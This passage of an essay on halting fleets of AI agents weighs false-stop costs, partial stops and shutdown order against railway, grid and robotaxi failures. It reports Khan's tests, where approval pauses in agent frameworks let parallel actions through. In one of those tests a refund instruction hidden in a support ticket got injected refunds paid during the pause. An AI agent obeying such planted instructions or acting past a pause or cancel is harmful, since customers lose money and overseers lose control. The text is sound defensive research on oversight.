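| What the agents are doing | Harm avoided by stopping five minutes sooner | Average gain a day | Average cost of false stops a day |
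|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds that nobody can recover | $120,000 | $120 | $100 |
| Paying refunds, half of which the bank can recover | $60,000 | $60 | $100 |
| Drafting replies that staff can delete | $500 | $0.50 | $100 |

With these numbers, the same sensor is worth paying for on irreversible refunds but not on drafts, so the retailer could apply it only to refunds. It could also hold just the suspicious refund while the agent handles other complaints. A false stop would then cost much less, which would justify a more sensitive trigger.

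Relaying the alarm is worth the cost only if danger to one agent probably means danger to the rest. If the thief has taken over a single sub-agent, stopping that one saves 1/200 of the $120,000, or $600, and stopping the other 199 saves nothing. The average gain falls to 60 cents a day, while relayed false alarms still cost $100 a day. If each alarm stopped only the agent that raised it, false stops would cost about 50 cents a day, assuming the $5,000 divides evenly among the agents.

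Clustering makes the calculation harder, because false stops may come just when stopping costs the most. San Francisco's cars stalled during a power cut, when ambulances and fire engines most needed clear roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen cars in an earthquake, flood or fire. For the retailer, suppose one false stop in ten comes in the holiday rush, when it costs $100,000, and the others still cost $5,000. The average cost is then

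(0.9 × $5,000) + (0.1 × $100,000) = $14,500,

and false stops cost $290 a day. The trigger is no longer worth having, even for refunds that nobody can recover. An operator who measured the cost only on ordinary days would have reached the opposite conclusion.

A false stop can also do irreversible harm. A delayed ambulance is the clearest example, but an agent that halts after cancelling a customer's credit and before paying out the cash may also do lasting damage on a smaller scale. Irreversible actions therefore don't always call for a sensitive trigger. The designer has to consider what happens if the action stops halfway as well as what happens if it goes ahead.

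### The missing figures

No operator of a large agent fleet appears to have published how often its agents halt for no good reason. Ghifiardi's trap wrongly cut off one agent in a small trial, but a single case isn't enough to estimate the rate in a working fleet.

Waymo probably has some of the best evidence on any kind of fleet. The useful figure would be the share of confirmation requests that staff answered by just telling the car to go, on ordinary days and during the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative cited trade secrets in refusing to give a state commission the number of stalled vehicles and a timeline. Waymo later shared data on the stoppages with the city, but at the hearing in March it still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each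 car. San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's own records couldn't give a full picture of the effect on emergency services.

For each halt, an operator of AI agents would need to record:

- what tripped the sensor, and which other agents halted within the same few minutes;
- whether a person who examined the case afterwards found a real danger;
- how long the restart took, and what the halt cost;
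- what the agent would probably have done next, which the operator can estimate by re-running it on dummy services.

The record must include the cause of each halt because halts with different causes can look the same from outside. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that blocked San Francisco's streets because they had run out of charge. Such halts have no bearing on how sensitive a safety trigger should be. The operator also needs a count of the dangers that the sensor missed, because otherwise a sensor that never trips would look safest.

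Measuring the rate of isolated false halts wouldn't take long. If a fleet runs for *n* agent-days without one, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below 3 ÷ *n* per agent per day, with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 agents completes 30,000 agent-days in a month, so a month without an isolated false halt would be enough to show a rate below one in 10,000.

Shared failures are much harder to measure, because a thousand agents on the same network on the same day provide only one test of what happens when that network fails. An operator who simply waited would need 3,000 days without such a failure, or more than eight years, to show that they happen on fewer than one day in 1,000. The operator could learn more quickly by cutting a link or slowing the payment service during a drill and counting how many healthy agents halt.

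If nearly all false halts are isolated, the retailer can let each sub-agent halt freely and require a second alarm before the whole fleet stops. If false halts come in clusters, a second alarm won't help much, and the retailer would do better to spend the money on restarting many agents quickly.

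## Is a partly stopped fleet safer than a running one?

If sub-agents can halt one at a time, part of a fleet will often be stopped while the rest keeps working. Partial stopping is dangerous on a freight train, because when the front cars have braked and the rear ones haven't, the rear cars push into the front ones, which is called run-in. Whether a partly stopped fleet of agents has a similar risk depends on what connects the agents.

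Steel couplers connect every car to its neighbours, but agents are connected more loosely, and often not at all. One agent may need another's result before it can start, two may write to the same record, or one may put jobs in a queue that another empties. The retailer's 200 sub-agents hardly affect one another, since each works through its own complaints. If 150 of them halt, the other 50 carry on, and refunds to a thief fall from five a second to 1.25. Stopping part of such a fleet is clearly better than stopping none of it.

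A partial stop can still cause harm if the agents that halt were keeping the others in check. Suppose a retailer's agents issue refunds through a payment service, and another agent reviews the large ones. The service pays any refund that the reviewer hasn't blocked within a minute. If only the reviewer halts, every large refund goes through. The retailer should stop the agents that issue refunds before the one that reviews them or, better, have the payment service pay large refunds only after the reviewer approves them.

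### A charge without a parcel

Now take two agents that do depend on each other. The retailer uses a payment agent and a delivery agent for new orders, and each order goes like this:

1. The delivery agent reserves the item.
2. The payment agent charges the customer's card.
3. The payment agent marks the order as paid.
4. The delivery agent sends the parcel. If an order is still unmarked after ten minutes, it cancels the order and releases the item to somebody else.

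A sensor halts the payment agent, and the delivery agent carries on. The result depends on where the halt fell:

| The payment agent halts | If the delivery agent keeps running | If the delivery agent halts too |
|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | It cancels the order, and nobody has paid | The order waits |
| After the charge, before the mark | It cancels the order, and the customer has paid for nothing | The order and the item wait until somebody adds the mark |
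| After the mark | It sends the parcel | The parcel is late |

The middle row is the closest to run-in. Both agents have done what their designer intended, but one acts on a record that the other would have corrected half a second later.

If a sensor halts all the retailer's payment agents together, the number of orders caught in that gap is

**orders per second × seconds between the charge and the mark.**

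At ten orders a second, a half-second gap covers five orders. If the agents waited thirty seconds for the bank's confirmation before marking an order, the gap would cover 300.

But the delivery agent does no damage until the ten minutes are up. A stop order that reaches it before then saves all five orders, and so does a person who adds the missing marks in that time. Coupled agents therefore don't need to halt at the same instant, as long as they all halt before the shortest deadline between them runs out.

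Whether the case in the bottom row is harmless depends on why the payment agent halted. If it was charging stolen cards, the delivery agent is now sending goods to the thief and should halt as well.

### A pause that holds one branch

A partial halt can also happen inside a single agent's run, where the operator may not expect one. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, the toolkits with which developers build agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Such frameworks usually let an operator pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. Khan argues that operators take these controls to make four promises:

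- While a run waits for approval, none of its sensitive actions takes effect.
- An action that somebody rejects never happens.
- When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the operator sees that a run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

None of the six frameworks kept all four. Their makers hadn't formally promised to, and Khan describes the gaps as a mismatch with what people expect and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

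The most serious gap comes from a feature that saves time. When an agent asks for two actions at once, the framework runs them side by side, as "siblings". If one branch pauses for approval, only that branch waits. The sibling's action goes ahead during the pause, and a person who then clicks "reject" is too late to prevent it. Khan found this in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. (CrewAI asks for feedback only after the action has happened.)

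To find out how far the leak extends, he ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. So the pause stops the workflow only at the end of the current step. A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because that step finishes before anyone can answer the request.

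### 215 runs out of 1,200

Those tests used no language model, so they show what the frameworks allow and not how often it happens. Khan then had four models do three tasks on LangGraph, a hundred times each:

| Model | Runs in which a sensitive action went through during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
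| All four | 215 of 1,200 |

The action went through every time a model requested it in the same turn as something harmless, such as a lookup. This was close to guaranteed, because Khan had put the approval pause on one branch of the workflow and the sensitive action on the other. How often the models made the two requests together varied, but he had chosen the three tasks on which they did so most. The overall rate of 18 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

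Other tests by Khan point in both directions. On a customer-service benchmark that he didn't write, he recorded 71 batches of requests that included a sensitive action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did put two or more sensitive actions together in nine of its 52 batches. When he gave it jobs with two separate parts, such as releasing some software and telling the team, it asked for both at once in all 500 runs. The task seems to matter more than the model's caution. (All these models are old by now, and newer ones may bundle more or less.)

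An attacker can also cause the leak. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside its lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went out during the pause that should have held them. This result probably matters more to the retailer than the 215, because its sub-agents read messages from strangers all day.

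Evidence from real use is thinner. Khan collected thirteen public reports from developers whose pauses, resumptions or cancellations had gone wrong. None of the reports describes a sibling's action going through while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is possible, but the reports would look the same if it hardly ever happened.

### Cancelled actions that still arrive

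In all six frameworks, an action already under way could still take effect after the operator had seen the run cancelled. In Python, this depended on how the developer had written the tool. The framework could interrupt some tools cleanly, but those same tools finished anyway if they ran on a separate thread (a parallel line of work within the program). An operator who presses "cancel" can't easily tell which kind is running.

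Time limits varied more. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't let developers apply the toolkit's built-in time limit to a tool it can't interrupt, which at least avoids implying that the limit would stop the tool. CrewAI kept the operator waiting past the deadline, and the action still took effect.

Restarting caused a different problem in LangGraph. Both versions resume from the start of the paused step, so they repeated any action the step had taken before the pause. If the payment agent charges a card and then pauses for approval in the same step, it charges the card again when it resumes. Three of the other frameworks kept a record of finished work and didn't repeat it. An operator who counted the damage from a partial stop before restarting would miss these second charges.

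### One gate for every action

Khan reasons that when one action needs approval, a framework that runs actions side by side has three options. It can make the other actions wait their turn, which loses the speed of running them together. It can let them run anyway, which is the leak. Or it can check each action at a point that the step's own schedule doesn't control.

He built the last of these as a separate program called SoundGate. Each request carries the name of its run and a key for the particular action, such as "refund, order 5512". The gate then follows four rules, one for each promise:

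- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It permanently refuses an action that somebody has rejected.
- It refuses a second request with the same run and key.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run.

A short piece of code around each tool performs the action only after the gate releases it. Lookups and drafts don't go through the gate, so the agent can continue them. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In twenty customer-service conversations, the gate released all twenty of the agent's legitimate changes, delaying each by about a millisecond.

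All this depends on complete mediation, which means that every route to an effect has to pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act as freely as before. Zhu and Wang's barriers depend on much the same condition. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all of the tools' network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, instead of acting unnoticed. Shared files and memory need separate restrictions.

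The gate doesn't protect the customer who has paid and received nothing, because it applies to one action at a time, and the delivery agent's cancellation is a legitimate action from a run that nobody has stopped. Khan describes the same problem with multi-stage payments, where the first stage still stands if somebody approves it and then rejects the second. He also acknowledges that while the gate holds one action, another branch can read information that is about to go out of date and base its plan on it.

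### When the load moves to the next line

Critics of local halting worry that units that halt push their work onto those still running. This has happened on a very large scale in electricity grids. The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

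A protective relay disconnects a power line when it senses a fault, without waiting for a control room. Some relays, known as "zone 3", also cover faults well beyond their own line, in case the equipment there doesn't respond. At 4:05:57 that afternoon, one of these relays disconnected a major line in Ohio that had no fault. The line was carrying far too much current at low voltage, which produced the same reading as a distant fault. The power moved to other lines and overloaded them. In less than five minutes, relays with this kind of setting had disconnected thirteen other important lines.

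Those relays all worked as they were set to. The investigators concluded that the relays hadn't caused the blackout but had made it spread much farther and faster. Without them, each overloaded line might have lasted another twenty or thirty minutes before it sagged into something, and operators could have used that time to deliberately cut off some customers to relieve the rest of the grid.

But local disconnection also helped contain the damage. Later in the afternoon, tripped lines separated some areas from the unstable part of the grid, and most of New England kept its power.

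The same overload is easy to work out for a fleet. If the agents are busy for a share *u* of their capacity, a share *h* of them halts, and the orchestrator gives their work to the others, then

load on each remaining agent = *u* ÷ (1 − *h*).

When agents are 80 per cent busy, halting a fifth of them, or 40 of the retailer's 200, brings the rest to full capacity. At 95 per cent, halting ten is enough. If any more halt, calls start to time out, which can trip more sensors.

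Unlike electricity, which has to flow through the remaining lines at once, a complaint can sit in a queue until tomorrow. The overload happens only if the orchestrator reassigns the work immediately, and a designer can configure it not to. Leaving the halted agents' complaints where they are and taking in new ones more slowly reduces the load, as cutting off some customers does on a power grid. This doesn't work for orders with a ten-minute deadline, so here too the coupled tasks are the difficult ones.

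Reassigning a half-finished task also creates a risk that the new agent will charge the customer again. Khan's gate might not prevent this, because it recognises a repeated action only within the same run, and the new agent may well be on a different one. A designer could treat the whole fleet as a single run, but then cancelling any part of that run would cancel all of it.

### Between stations

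Railways have had to decide where a train should stop as well as how quickly. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern British train standing at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, Perez explains, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can brake at once or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. Continuing to a station takes longer, but a burning carriage is more dangerous in a tunnel than at a platform.

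An agent can halt safely at any point where nothing is half done. The payment agent will next reach such a point right after it marks the order as paid, which is at most half a second away, so it should finish marking the order and then halt.

This arrangement worries people who pull the alarm and see nothing happen. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke. The passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Something similar happened at Clapham Common ten years later, when around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out on their own. Perez points out that the alarms worked both times, but nobody told the passengers.

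An operator who orders a halt and sees an agent still working may start shutting agents down by force at the worst moment. The agent's supervising program should confirm the order at once and give a deadline for the halt. If the agent is still running at the deadline, the supervising program should cut it off, even mid-task. An alarm raised by the agent also needs an answer, as the failed abort command in one of Anthropic's incidents showed.

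### The train at Nantes

A system that stops in a good place also needs something to keep it there. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and went to a hotel for the night. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs what happened next, largely from the locomotive's event recorder.

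Two kinds of brake were holding the train. The engineer had tightened seven hand brakes, which are purely mechanical, although the railway's instructions called for at least nine on a train that long. The locomotives' air brakes were also on, which need a running engine to keep up their pressure. He tested the hand brakes without releasing the air brakes, so he couldn't tell that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone.

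Shortly before midnight, firefighters following the railway's instructions shut down the one running locomotive to put out a fire in it. Air then leaked from the brakes at about 1 psi a minute. By 12:58 a.m. the pressure in the locomotives' brakes had fallen from 70 psi to 27, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

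The falling pressure didn't put the brakes on in every car, as it would have if a hose had burst. The Board tested a similar train and found that the pressure fell too slowly to apply them. Air from each car's tank probably seeped back into the pipe through the charging groove about as fast as the pipe lost it, so the pressure difference that moves the control valve never built up. A leaking brake pipe is therefore a much less reliable lease than calculations from leakage limits suggest, because the pressure can run out without stopping anything. A credential that expires on a service's clock doesn't have this weakness.

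The locomotives broke away from the derailed cars and stopped on an upward slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, the front section rolled back towards the town and hit the section behind it.

Perez notes that most of the new rules that followed concerned how to secure a train that had already stopped. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada asked for additional physical defences against runaways in *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014).

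A halted agent can start running again. Many hosting systems automatically restart a program that has stopped, and many queues hand an unfinished job to another worker after a while. A pause that depends on a supervising program ends when that program stops, much as the air brakes at Nantes lost their hold after the locomotive was shut down. Revoking a credential still works with everything else switched off, provided the services check it. The retailer can test this by halting the fleet, switching off the supervisors and confirming that no sub-agent can pay a refund.

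### At once or in order

An immediate local halt suits agents whose tasks are independent and whose actions nobody can undo. The retailer's complaint sub-agents are an example, since nobody else is waiting for their results and each extra second may cost $400 in refunds.

Shutting agents down in a set sequence suits those that depend on one another, if the harm is slow enough to allow it. Engineers at chemical plants settle the sequence in advance because a sudden loss of power can leave a reaction running out of control. Perez also cites the US order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, which took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

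For a fleet, a sensible order would be to stop taking in new work, let each agent reach its next platform within a fixed time, and leave the reviewers and record-keepers until last. The wait is worth it when

**harm per second × seconds to wind down < half-finished tasks × cost of repairing each.**

Suppose an ordered shutdown takes ten seconds, while an immediate halt would leave five broken orders that cost $50 each to fix, or $250 in all. If the agents are issuing five $80 refunds a second and all of them go to a thief, the retailer would lose $4,000 during the ordered shutdown, so it should halt everything immediately. If only one refund in a hundred is wrong, it would lose $40, and the ordered shutdown is better.

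A hijacked agent is a special case because an orderly shutdown gives the intruder extra time and relies on the agent to use it well. The gateway can control the sequence instead, by refusing new charges immediately while still allowing the calls that finish an existing order, such as the one that marks it as paid. But somebody has to list those calls beforehand, and an intruder could misuse any on the list.

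### An experiment on coupled agents

The dollar figures above are invented, and no published experiment appears to have measured the real trade-off. Researchers could do so by running the same stream of dummy orders through a fleet many times, with the same fault planted at the same moment, and changing only how the fleet stops. Across the runs, either no agents would halt, only the payment agents would halt, all agents would halt at once, or all agents would halt in sequence. The researchers would repeat these runs with none, a quarter, half and all of the orders needing two agents.

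They should choose the steps at which the halts fall. If an order takes ten seconds and the dangerous gap lasts half a second, a randomly timed halt lands in the gap 5 per cent of the time. It would take 59 such halts to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it even once, since

1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 95 per cent.

The researchers should test whether overload spreads as it did in 2003 by running the fleet at 80 and at 95 per cent of capacity. At each level, some runs should leave the halted agents' work in the queue and others should reassign it. The researchers should count broken and repeated orders only after the fleet has restarted and the longest deadline has passed, then compare them with the harmful payments that each kind of stop prevented.

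If the broken orders cost less than the prevented payments would have, even when every order needs two agents, then run-in is mostly a problem for trains, and designers can let each agent halt whenever its own sensors trip. If the broken orders cost more once a quarter of orders need two agents, designers should put agents that share orders into small groups and halt each group together.
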